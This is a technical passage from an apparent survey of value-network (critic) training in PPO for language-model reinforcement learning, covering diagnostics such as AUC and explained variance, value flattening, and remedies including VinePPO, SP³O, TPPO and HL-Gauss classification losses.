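EVPO scored highest on all four tasks, including mathematics, where the methods without a value network had beaten PPO. Each score is the best of a run's evaluations on 32 tasks with 16 attempts each. EVPO's lead over DAPO in mathematics is 3.1 points, or about one problem in 32, which is too small to rely on. Its lead on Sokoban is much larger. Early noise may plausibly do lasting damage there, since a policy generates its own later data, but the paper gives only one score per method, with no spread over repeated runs.

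On Sokoban, WebShop and mathematics, EVPO used the average return often at first and less often as the value network improved. On FrozenLake, it went back to the average around step 80, when training stalled. The team also tested switching points of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero gave the best results. Training started slowly with the negative values, and it started normally but later collapsed with the positive ones.

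The guarantee that the rule picks the less noisy baseline holds only when the variances are exact. In practice the program estimates them from a small group of completions, and Pan and colleagues give no bound on how often the rule picks the noisier baseline. If every completion in a group receives the same reward, the variance of the returns is zero and explained variance is undefined.

### Ranking completions

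A ranking check tests whether correct completions get higher predictions than incorrect ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct completion gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the four-completion example, the AUC is 1 for network A and 0 for network B.

When the AUC is computed over all completions, a network can score higher by recognising which problems are easy. Computing the AUC separately for each problem and averaging the results tests whether the network can distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. The average includes only problems that have both good and bad attempts.

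*Unlocking the Critic* reports both measures for nine checkpoints of its value network, saved every 100 steps. Ten versions of the policy each wrote 32 completions for each of the same 512 problems, and every checkpoint scored all of them. From step 100 to step 900, overall AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.965 and within-problem AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.842. Always preferring the shorter completion would have given a within-problem AUC of 0.583.

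The explained variance logged during training rose from −32 at the start to about 0.55 at step 800. Across the nine checkpoints, its correlation with within-problem AUC was 0.91. The paper concludes that explained variance indicates ranking quality and takes little compute. But explained variance and AUC both generally rise during training, so nine checkpoints from one run are weak evidence that explained variance would identify a network that ranks badly.

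#### Early prefixes

Those scores come from the last token, where the network has the whole solution as input. Policy updates also need predictions at earlier tokens, and these are much less informative about individual attempts. The researchers cut 1,024 completions at different lengths and compared the predictions at those points with the final outcomes. Of the 128 problems, 46 had both correct and incorrect completions.

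| Tokens visible | Overall AUC | Within-problem AUC | Share of prediction variance between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 512 | 0.961 | 0.477 | 99.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |

For the first 512 tokens, the network does little more than estimate how hard the problem is, so an overall AUC of 0.96 at this stage is almost no evidence of how well it assigns credit to individual tokens.

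A within-problem AUC near 0.5 can occur even when the predictions are accurate. If every attempt still has the same chance of success after 256 tokens, no network can rank the attempts better than chance. Similarly, predictions that stay flat within a completion are a fault only where the true values change.

#### Predictions on the wrong scale

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can miss errors in their size, which affect the advantages. From step 200 to step 300 of the same run, overall AUC rose from 0.923 to 0.930 and explained variance on the test completions rose from 0.46 to 0.52. Yet at step 300 more than half of the predictions lay outside the possible range from 0 to 1, and the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect completions had risen from 0.46 to 1.08. The most likely explanation is that the predictions had shifted upwards, which affects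 neither AUC nor explained variance.

Grouping prefixes by their predictions catches such shifts without extra sampling. Among prefixes with predictions near 0.7, about 70% of the completions should succeed. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) reports the average gap between predicted and observed success over such groups for a value network that scores a model's use of tools. The gap was 0.238 without pretraining, 0.137 after pretraining on randomly chosen data, and 0.043 after pretraining on a deliberate mix of questions that the model could and couldn't answer without tools. A ranking test is still needed, because a network that always predicts the overall success rate passes this check.

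Grouping by length also helps to interpret the finding in *Unlocking the Critic* that, among completions of the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones received lower predictions. The correlation between length and prediction was −0.43. The average prediction for correct completions fell from 0.92 for the shortest tenth to 0.61 for those just below the length limit. The paper calls this a length bias.

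Predicting lower values for long correct answers is not necessarily an error in a value network. Long completions in this run were wrong more often, so a network that cannot reliably distinguish correct answers from wrong ones should lower its prediction when the text is long, even though this also lowers it for long answers that are correct. Across all completions, the average prediction fell from 0.88 in the shortest tenth to 0.13 at the length limit, while actual accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14, so the predictions were about right at both ends. The pattern becomes dangerous if the prediction serves as the reward, as it does later in that paper, because the policy can then raise its reward by changing the length of its completions.

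### Comparing predictions with sampled continuations

The most direct check is to sample $K$ continuations from a prefix and compare their success rate with the network's prediction. It is the only one of these checks that estimates the true value of an individual prefix. Suppose the network predicts 0.6 and the continuations succeed at a rate of 0.75. With 8 continuations, the standard error is about 0.15, so the difference could easily be chance. With 256, the standard error is about 0.027, so the difference is more than five standard errors.

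To measure the network's average error, a few continuations from many prefixes are enough. The squared difference between a prediction and an observed success rate $\hat p$ is too large on average, because it includes the sampling noise in $\hat p$. Subtracting an estimate of that noise corrects it:

$$\big(V_\phi(h)-\hat p\big)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K-1}.$$

If the network's prediction is off by 0.1 and the true rate is 0.75, the raw squared difference with $K$ = 8 averages 0.033, of which 0.023 is noise. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.01, the square of the network's error. The correction is accurate only on average, so the result for a single prefix can be negative.

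The compute required depends mostly on $K$, the number of continuations per prefix. With 200 prefixes and 2,500 tokens per continuation, $K = 8$ requires generating 4 million tokens. That is less than one training batch of 1,024 completions with 5,000 tokens each. $K = 256$ requires 128 million tokens, or about 25 such batches. A developer could therefore run the check with $K = 8$ every hundred steps or so and use $K = 256$ only to diagnose a particular failure.

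The continuations must come from the current policy, with its usual sampling settings and no more tokens than remain under the length limit. *Unlocking the Critic* shows how much the limit matters. When the researchers cut long completions to 1,024 tokens but kept their eventual outcomes, the network's explained variance was 0.55. When they made the policy stop at 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% of completions finished and explained variance was −0.49.

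### What continuations revealed in VinePPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues applied the continuation check to a standard PPO value network, using 256 continuations from each reasoning step. The results below are for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics.

The network's explained variance looked good, at 0.7 to 0.9 across the VinePPO tasks. VinePPO measured it against the success rates of the continuations instead of single returns, which removes the luck term $R$ from the formula and raises the score. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a network with an error variance of 0.02 has an explained variance of 0.28 against single returns and 0.78 against exact success rates. The VinePPO figures therefore can't be compared with the explained variance in most training logs.

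The network was bad at choosing between possible next steps. The researchers sampled five from the same point in a solution and checked whether the network gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected from guessing. A network can fail this test and still have a high explained variance. If true values range widely across problems, with a standard deviation of 0.35, errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 still leave an explained variance of about 0.8. But the true values of two next steps often differ by only a few hundredths, and errors of 0.15 hide such differences.

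The team also counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the reference value. The value network's accuracy rose to 65% over training, while averages of nine continuations scored 70% to 90%. When the reference value is exactly 0.5, an average of nine can never count as correct, because the closest possible averages, 4/9 and 5/9, are both 0.056 away. The high scores therefore imply that most prefixes had success rates near 0 or 1, where a few continuations nearly always have the same outcome. Averages of continuations would score lower on tasks that stay uncertain for longer.

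The network's errors grew towards the end of a solution, while those of the continuation averages shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the network had memorised typical openings and generalised poorly to later text, which is more varied. The errors may also have grown because true values move towards 0 or 1 as a solution develops, so a network that mostly predicts the problem's difficulty becomes less accurate even if it ranks attempts better.

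These results come from one training recipe. The paper lists a single learning rate for PPO, 0.000001. If the value network also used that rate, its learning rate was a tenth of verl's default for value networks, which could explain part of the network's weakness.

#### Replacing the network

VinePPO uses continuations in place of the value network during training. It splits each solution into steps at line breaks and punctuation. A step's advantage is the success rate of continuations that start after the step minus the success rate of those that start before it. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

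In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find $g(4)$ given $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$. The model proposes to find $f(4)$, when it should find the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$. That step gets an advantage of −0.6. The later steps, which carry out the mistaken plan, get 0 because the solution has already failed. Subtracting the prompt's average reward would give every step the same negative advantage.

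VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and 9 times fewer with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. The two methods shared every setting except the value estimates, and the team had tuned those settings for PPO, so this is good evidence that more accurate values can improve a policy. The gap was wider at higher sampling temperatures, probably because a value network has more trouble generalising over varied text. At a temperature of 1.0, PPO diverged, while VinePPO learned faster than it did at lower temperatures.

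### When better predictions do not improve the policy

In the exploratory T1 runs, by contrast, a better value network did not visibly help the policy. When Yang and colleagues raised the value network's learning rate, its explained variance first became positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

They attribute this to the tasks and the reward. On hard tasks, nearly every attempt scored 0, including attempts that had completed part of the work. A value network can predict those zeros very accurately, but the advantages are then also close to zero, and the policy learns nothing about which attempts came closer. More accurate predictions can't fix this, because the reward doesn't distinguish between those attempts. In VinePPO's experiments, the models often solved the problems, so there were differences in value between steps for an accurate value network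 to predict.

Yang and colleagues therefore recommend judging the value network by its explained variance, and the policy by the tests it passes, the tasks it completes and its results on held-out problems. If explained variance improves while the reward stays flat, they advise checking how difficult the tasks are and how detailed the reward is, as well as tuning the optimiser.

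## When predictions stay flat within a completion

A value network can distinguish good solutions from bad ones and still miss the step that made the difference. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a completion in which the model correctly derives $\sin^2 x=0$ but then states that $x=0$ is the only solution, although $x=\pi$ also works. Based on continuations sampled before and after that statement, the chance of success fell by 0.992, but the value network predicted a rise of 0.036. In another completion, a correct counting step raised the measured chance by 0.430, but the network predicted a fall.

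Such errors change how the policy update divides credit between tokens. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that token, so

$$\hat A_t-\hat A_{t+1}=V_\phi(h_{t+1})-V_\phi(h_t).$$

Suppose the network predicted 0.5 before the false claim and 0.536 after it, and the completion failed. The claim's first token gets an advantage of −0.5 and the first token after the claim gets −0.536, so the update penalises the later text slightly more than the mistake. Exact values would give advantages of about −1 at the start of the claim and about 0 after it.

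### Good ranking, poor tracking

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this failure value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with ordinary PPO, then estimated the true value at 19 evenly spaced points in each of 64 completions, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The measured changes in value between neighbouring points varied widely, while the changes the network predicted clustered near zero. Over training, the network's average prediction for a completion better separated correct completions from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each completion.

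Wang and colleagues counted how often the predicted and measured changes between two points a tenth of the completion apart had the same sign. In PPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model, this sign accuracy fell from 50.34% to 45.91%, where guessing would give 50%.

A value network can rank completions well even when its predictions track changes within a completion little better than chance. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a PPO value network gave the higher prediction to the successful completion in about 78% of pairs at the last position tested. Yet the correlation between its predicted and measured changes from step to step was near zero for the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of the text. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the prediction at the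 final token was a strong measure of confidence in an answer.

As with the value network in the VinePPO experiments, part of the explanation is that errors too small to change the ranking of whole completions can still hide the difference between neighbouring steps. For example, if the value changes by 0.04 between two points and each prediction has an independent error with standard deviation 0.15, the predicted change has the right sign only about 57% of the time.

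Small steps don't explain a missed drop of 0.992. A network can also react late, once the text has made the outcome obvious. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from TPPO's, reports that predictions for correct and wrong completions separated only near the end. A network that reacts late can still rank finished completions, but it credits the wrong tokens. Neither explanation accounts for accuracy below 50%. That suggests a systematic drift, such as predictions that fall with length while the measured values rise, but the TPPO paper doesn't test for one.

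### What flat predictions cost

At λ = 1, a prediction that is accurate for the prompt and constant afterwards serves as the same kind of baseline as a group mean. Flattening alone therefore doesn't make PPO noisier than a group-mean method, but it removes the main reason to train a value network.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found that a value network's predictions were about as accurate as the average return for each problem. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained the network on its completions, and compared the predictions with reference values at about 5,000 prefixes. The network's mean absolute error was 0.161 on data it had not trained on, compared with 0.164 for the average return of 40 completions of the same problem. Training on the test data lowered the network's error only to 0.152. Each reference value came from 20 continuations, which adds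 noise of about 0.09 when success and failure are equally likely and makes all methods look more alike.

The prefixes contained more information than the network used. Chen and colleagues also made predictions by averaging the rewards of completions that had produced the same numbers so far, and this simple rule had an error of 0.136. On science questions, where intermediate numbers are rare, the rule did no better than the group mean.

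Flat predictions do more harm when λ is below 1. If the prediction never changes, every TD error is zero until the reward arrives, and the advantage is $\lambda^{T-t}(R-V_\phi)$. With λ = 0.95, the policy learns almost entirely from the last few dozen tokens.

SPPO makes the prediction constant within a completion by training the network to predict one value per prompt. Every token's advantage is then the reward minus that value. On five math tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1% with SPPO, 57.4% with GRPO and 56.4% with ordinary PPO. In the TPPO paper's comparison, SPPO beat PPO by 1.0 point on a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.5 points on an 8-billion-parameter one. Discarding the predictions within a completion evidently didn't hurt performance, as one would expect if they contained little information.

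### When the true value is flat too

A flat prediction is correct for many completions. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations at every step of completions by Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that steps which clearly changed the outcome were fairly rare. For the smallest model, the chance of success stayed above one half from start to finish in 24% of completions with long-reasoning mode off and 61% with it on.

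Some steps are decisive, but they can look like any others. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this had no effect. It later wrote that the coordinates of point A might be wrong and found a sign error, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to identify decisive steps from the text, using the continuation results as ground truth. These models came close to the best score that label noise allows on wrong completions, but recovered only a small part of the available signal on correct ones. Since a value network works from the same text, its predictions may stay flat even with better targets.

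### The variance term in the loss

With an outcome reward and Monte Carlo targets, every prefix of a completion has the same target $R$. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction over the completion. Li and colleagues split the loss for one completion into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance of the predictions within the completion. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the reward is 1, the squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. Of this, 0.25 is the squared error of the average prediction and 0.06 is the variance. A constant prediction of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, so for this completion, flat predictions with the same average have a lower loss.

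Squared-error regression can still favor predictions that change within a completion. Suppose the return is 0 or 1 and each completion has two prefixes. The first has a value of 0.5, and the second has a value of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, depending on whether the step between them is good or bad. A network that predicts these values exactly has a variance term of 0.04 on every completion. Its mean prediction is 0.7 after a good step and 0.3 after a bad one, so the squared error of the mean prediction averages 0.13 and the total loss is 0.17. A network that always predicts 0.5 has no variance term, but its total loss is 0.25.

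The conditional-mean proof still holds, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the variance term does not move the optimum away from the true values. The predictions must therefore flatten because of limited data and how the optimiser approaches that optimum.

Limited data matters because a single completion doesn't show which of its steps changed the expected return. The network can learn this only by comparing completions with different steps. Until it has, varying its predictions within a completion increases the second term without reducing the first, so a flat prediction is the best available guess.

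### Neighbouring prefixes give similar gradients

Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so the network gives them almost identical hidden states. The value head's gradient is the prediction error times the hidden state, so when the errors have the same sign, both prefixes change the head's weights in nearly the same direction.

Suppose two hidden states are $u+d$ and $u-d$, where $u$ is the part they share and $d$ is small and perpendicular to $u$. Gradient descent on the head reduces the error in the average of the two predictions at a rate proportional to $|u|^2$, and the error in their difference at a rate proportional to $|d|^2$. If $d$ is a tenth as long as $u$, the difference takes about 100 times as long to learn. Using Adam and training the transformer body change this ratio, but the model still tends to learn the average first.

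Li and colleagues found that hidden states and gradients within a completion stayed closely aligned throughout PPO training, though the gradients became less similar as tokens got further apart. When the loss covers thousands of positions, most of their gradients add up to one update that moves all the predictions towards the outcome.

The team also looked for flattening outside language, in the grid game FrozenLake, where the chance of reaching the goal from each cell can serve as ground truth. When they enlarged the maze but kept the training settings fixed, the predictions became smoother from cell to cell and less accurate. This shows that flattening isn't limited to transformers or text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two proposed causes, because a larger maze also leaves less data for each cell, and undertraining would have the same effect.

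### SP³O: fewer positions in the loss

Li and colleagues' remedy, sparse proximal policy optimization (SP³O), applies the value loss only at the positions 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each completion. For completions of at least 6,144 tokens, it also applies the loss at 95%. The network still makes a prediction at every token, and the targets and the policy update don't change.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven mathematical tests and on six tests of other reasoning.

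| Method | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Other, 4B | Other, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.95 | 23.58 | 19.26 | 38.21 |
| PPO | 37.60 | 48.50 | 51.95 | 64.38 |
| GRPO | 39.26 | 47.91 | 56.44 | 64.91 |
| SP³O | 45.57 | 50.51 | 59.28 | 66.37 |

SP³O scored highest in every column, but its lead over PPO in mathematics shrank from 8.0 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.0 at 8 billion. Its predictions were also closer to the measured values, with squared error 36% lower at 30% of the completion, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. SP³O trains the network at those same positions, so the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

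The ablations, all on the 4-billion-parameter model, show that sparsity alone doesn't produce SP³O's gain and that the choice of positions matters. Using three positions, at 20%, 50% and 80% of the completion, scored 44.65, close to the standard schedule. Using three random positions scored 36.59, slightly below ordinary PPO. If the program draws new random positions for each completion, the loss is a random sample of the dense loss, with fewer redundant gradients but nearly the same average.

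Training reward was high with three, four or eight positions and fell towards PPO's level with 16 and 64. In a 4,000-token completion, 16 positions are still about 250 tokens apart, so near-duplicate neighbours can't fully explain the drop. Thinning also doesn't weaken the variance term at the positions where the loss still applies, because the loss splits the same way for three positions as for three thousand, with the variance taken over the three.

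Fixed fractions also introduce a bias that the paper doesn't discuss, because whether a prefix enters the loss depends on the completion's final length. Suppose the policy is equally likely to continue a 900-token prefix to a correct answer at 1,000 tokens or a wrong one at 5,000. The prefix is at the 90% mark of the short completion, so the network trains on it with a target of 1. In the long completion, the loss applies only at tokens 1,500, 3,000 and 4,500, so the prefix is left out. Its value is 0.5, but the only target it receives is 1. Generalisation from other prefixes reduces the bias, and the scores show that the method can still work.

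The position near the end has a clearer effect. Including it reduced the share of repetitive outputs from 18.33% to 1.12%. Accuracy without it was 44.10. A developer who tries SP³O should keep that position and avoid random placement.

### TPPO: adding up changes in log-odds

Tracking-value PPO (TPPO) keeps the loss at every token and changes what the network outputs. Its design starts from Bayes' rule. With a reward of 0 or 1, the value $V_t=V^\pi(h_t)$ is the probability of success, and the next token $y_t$ is new evidence about it. Write $p_1=P(y_t\mid h_t,R=1)$ for the probability of that token among continuations that will succeed, and $p_0=P(y_t\mid h_t,R=0)$ for its probability among those that will fail. Then

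$$V_{t+1}=\frac{V_t\,p_1}{V_t\,p_1+(1-V_t)\,p_0}.$$

Dividing by the corresponding expression for $1-V_{t+1}$ cancels the denominator and leaves the odds:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}=\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_0},\qquad \log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}=\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}+\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Each token therefore adds a number to the log-odds of success. If a token appears in 2% of the continuations that succeed and 8% of those that fail, it divides the odds of success by four. A value of 0.5 drops to 0.2, and a value of 0.9 drops to 0.69. The changes in value differ, but the log-odds fall by 1.39 in both cases.

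A TPPO network outputs one number $f_\phi(h_i)$ per position and adds them up:

$$V_\phi(h_t)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}f_\phi(h_i)\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first output is the log-odds at the prompt, and each later output is a change added to the running total. A cross-entropy loss compares each total with the final outcome, so the method needs no extra completions or step labels. Each change affects every prediction from that point on, so its gradient is the sum of their errors.

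The identity is exact for the true values, but it doesn't force the learned changes to match the true ones. Any sequence of predictions strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as such a sum, so the new form affects only which predictions are easy to learn. The paper's appendix reports an average first output of −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If those figures are typical, nearly every problem starts at a value of 0.49, and the network adjusts for the problem's difficulty over the tokens that follow. The later outputs have a standard deviation of 0.0021, whereas a drop in value from 0.99 to 0.01 is a change of 9.2 in log-odds. TPPO therefore seems to learn gradual trends rather than sudden jumps like the one that motivated it.

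Wang and colleagues compared three value networks on an 8-billion-parameter policy that they kept fixed. The table gives sign accuracy in per cent.

| Output and loss | All measured changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7 | 51.1 |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.7 | 53.9 |

The 95% intervals for the last two rows overlap slightly in both columns. In full training runs, where each method had its own policy, the difference was larger. From step 200 onwards, TPPO's sign accuracy was 3.9 to 6.8 points above PPO's.

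### Small gains in accuracy and large gains in score

On seven mathematical tests, TPPO averaged 41.6 with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 34.6 for PPO and 35.4 for GRPO. With Qwen3-8B-Base, TPPO averaged 45.9, compared with 37.5 for PPO and 38.5 for GRPO. Its gains over PPO were therefore 7.0 and 8.4 points. TPPO kept its lead with one completion per prompt, which is too few for a group mean. On Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, it beat PPO by 3.6 points but GRPO by only 0.9.

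Sign accuracy understates improvements in predictions because it ignores the size of each change. A network that gets the sign right on one drop of 0.9 and on half of ten changes of 0.01 scores about 55%. Some of the measured changes are sampling noise, which no network could predict. A small improvement in the advantages can also compound over hundreds of updates, since each policy generates the completions used to train the next.

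At λ = 1, the policy update depends on the level of each prediction, and TPPO's predictions had a lower average error than PPO's at every tested position in solutions to AIME problems.

Wang and colleagues also report that, from step 200 onwards, the sign of the advantage agreed with a continuation-based reference 15.3 to 19.9 points more often under TPPO than under PPO. This probably has a simpler cause than better credit assignment. With a reward of 0 or 1, the advantage $R-V_\phi$ has the correct sign whenever the prediction lies strictly between 0 and 1, however inaccurate it is. TPPO's sigmoid σ guarantees this range, but an ordinary value network can predict 1.1 throughout a successful completion, which makes every advantage there negative. TPPO's sign can differ from the reference only where all the sampled continuations had the same outcome as the completion, because the reference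 advantage is then exactly zero. The improvement must therefore come from PPO's out-of-range predictions or from its policy reaching more prefixes whose outcome is already settled, and neither is evidence that TPPO tracks value better within a completion.

Keeping predictions in range explains only part of the gain in scores. The full gain came from combining the cumulative output with cross-entropy. A standard network with a sigmoid and cross-entropy did better than ordinary PPO but worse than TPPO, and the cumulative output with squared error deteriorated early in training.

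The PPO baseline may also have been weak. In the SP³O paper, which shares six authors with the TPPO paper, Qwen3-8B-Base trained with ordinary PPO scored 48.5 on the same seven tests, 11 points above the TPPO paper's PPO baseline and 2.6 above TPPO. The untrained model scored about the same in both papers, but the training problems differed. It is uncertain how much TPPO or SP³O would improve on a well-tuned PPO run at 8 billion parameters. SP³O's 2.0-point gain over the stronger baseline is the more cautious estimate.

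## Changing the network's output, loss or inputs

Most value networks have a linear head, which can output any number, even one outside the range of possible returns. Developers can prevent this by changing the head, as TPPO does with a sigmoid. They can also replace the squared-error loss, give the network information that the policy doesn't have, or have it generate written reasoning before it predicts.

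### Limiting predictions to the possible range

Qi and colleagues pass the head's output $z$ through a scaled arctangent:

$$V_\phi=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan z\Big).$$

An output of 0 gives a prediction at the midpoint of the reward range, an output of 1 gives a prediction three quarters of the way up, and no finite output gives a prediction at either end.

On a small set of solvable problems, with λ = 0.99 for the policy, a linear head made predictions far outside the range from 0 to 1, and the training reward was unstable. When an arctangent bounded the output, the reward approached 1. This was a stress test, so it probably exaggerates the benefit. In a run that worked well on about 40,300 problems, with completions of up to 24,000 tokens, removing the bound slowed the rise in training reward and lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME. The paper doesn't report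 repeated runs, but the two results agree.

The range has to cover the return, which can differ from the final reward. KL penalties at every token can lower the return by several points, so a lower limit based on the scores alone would be too high. A reward model's scores have no fixed maximum or minimum, so a developer who uses one has to clip the scores or choose a wide range.

A network with a bounded output trained on squared error corrects confident mistakes slowly. Suppose it predicts 0.99 and the completion fails. With a linear head, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to $z$ is 0.99. A bounded head multiplies this by the slope of the bounding function, which at that point is about 0.01 for a sigmoid and 0.0003 for the arctangent. The arctangent partly makes up for this by making extreme predictions harder to reach. A prediction of 0.99 requires a $z$ of about 32, compared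 with 4.6 for a sigmoid.

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, removes the problem for a sigmoid. For a reward $R$ of 0 or 1, the loss is $-R\log V_\phi-(1-R)\log(1-V_\phi)$. Its derivative with respect to $V_\phi$ has $V_\phi(1-V_\phi)$ in the denominator, which cancels the sigmoid's slope and leaves a gradient of $V_\phi-R$ with respect to the sigmoid's input. The confident mistake again produces a gradient of 0.99.

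### Training the value by classification

When the reward is 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success, so two-class cross-entropy is a natural loss. Venkatraman and colleagues used it for all their value networks after seeing a small improvement over squared error in early experiments. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss for models that refine a whole text over several denoising steps.

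The HL-Gauss loss extends classification to returns with more than two possible values. It divides the range of returns into bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each. Imani and White proposed it in 2018 for ordinary regression. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested classification losses for value functions on Atari games, chess, robot manipulation and the word game Wordle. *Start Classifying* (2026) applied HL-Gauss to PPO for language models.

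The head outputs one number per bin, and a softmax turns these into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$. To build the target, the program centres a bell curve with standard deviation σ on the observed return $y$. Each bin's target probability is the area of the curve above it:

$$q_i\propto\Phi\Big(\frac{z_i+\Delta/2-y}{\sigma}\Big)-\Phi\Big(\frac{z_i-\Delta/2-y}{\sigma}\Big).$$

Here $z_i$ is the centre of bin $i$, Δ is the bin width and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program rescales the areas to sum to 1 and minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$. For the policy update, it converts the prediction back to a single number, $V_\phi=\sum_i p_iz_i$, so the rest of PPO stays the same.

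Suppose an attempt at a programming task earns 0.65, and the network has six bins of width 0.2 between −0.1 and 1.1. The table compares the HL-Gauss target for σ = 0.15 with two simpler targets. A one-hot target puts all the weight on the nearest bin, and a two-hot target divides it between the nearest two.

| Bin centre | One-hot | Two-hot | HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
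| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Mean of the target** | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The one-hot target rounds the return to 0.6, and more data can't correct that error. The other two preserve the mean.

The bins need to extend far enough past the lowest and highest returns to hold the bell curve. With these six bins, the target for a return of 1 would lose the part of the curve above 1.1, and its mean would be 0.93. *Start Classifying* uses 101 bins over the same range with σ = 0.009, which leaves a margin of 11 standard deviations at each end.

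#### HL-Gauss against simpler losses

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with λ = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five sets of competition problems, with 256 answers per problem. The first column is the percentage of correct answers, and the second is the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once. All rows except DAPO, which has no value network, use PPO.

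| Method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| Squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two-class cross-entropy | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| One-hot, 101 bins | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| Two-hot, 101 bins | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| HL-Gauss, 101 bins | 18.74 | 48.06 |

HL-Gauss also beat squared error in three other comparisons, which strengthens the evidence that it helps. The average score rose from 15.33 to 17.18 with Qwen3-4B-Base, from 37.45 to 39.15 on mathematics with a code tool, and from 44.91 to 47.13 on questions that require searching for information.

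The paper concludes that smoothing the targets matters, since neither two-class cross-entropy nor a larger head was enough, but these controls are weaker evidence than they appear. With λ = 1, every return is 0 or 1, so the middle bins never receive target weight and all four classification losses estimate the same probability. If the one-hot and two-hot runs used the same 101 bins as HL-Gauss, their targets were almost identical. For a return of 1, the two-hot target puts 92% of its weight on the bin used by the one-hot target and the other 8% on the bin next to it. The two runs still finished 2.7 points apart, a gap nearly as large as HL-Gauss's lead over squared error.

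Either a little smoothing has a large effect, or scores would vary by a few points between repeated runs. The paper gives only one score per setting, so its results can't show which explanation is right. HL-Gauss scored 17.00 with σ = 0.012 and 16.48 with σ = 0.024, both below the two-hot run.

The squared-error baseline may also have had too low a learning rate. The value network's rate was twice the policy's, compared with ten times in verl's defaults. A loss that learns faster at that rate would show a larger gain over this baseline than over a well-tuned one.

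#### Better calibration, but not better separation

The researchers tested both networks on prefixes of AIME 2024 completions, cut at four points in each completion. They compared each prediction with a success rate estimated from 256 continuations. HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score, a mean squared error for predicted probabilities, by 19%. It also reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success, over groups of prefixes with similar predictions, by 18% to 0.213, but the network was still badly calibrated. The difference between the networks was largest for prefixes that would probably fail, whose values the squared-error network overestimated.

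The paper connects this overestimation to lopsided policy updates. With squared error, the average advantage was −0.597 in failed completions and +0.227 in successful ones, compared with −0.466 and +0.458 with HL-Gauss. According to the paper, standardising the advantages would not remove the imbalance, but standardising them over the whole batch does. If half the tokens come from successful completions, the squared-error advantages average −0.185, and subtracting that mean leaves averages of −0.412 for failed completions and +0.412 for successful ones.

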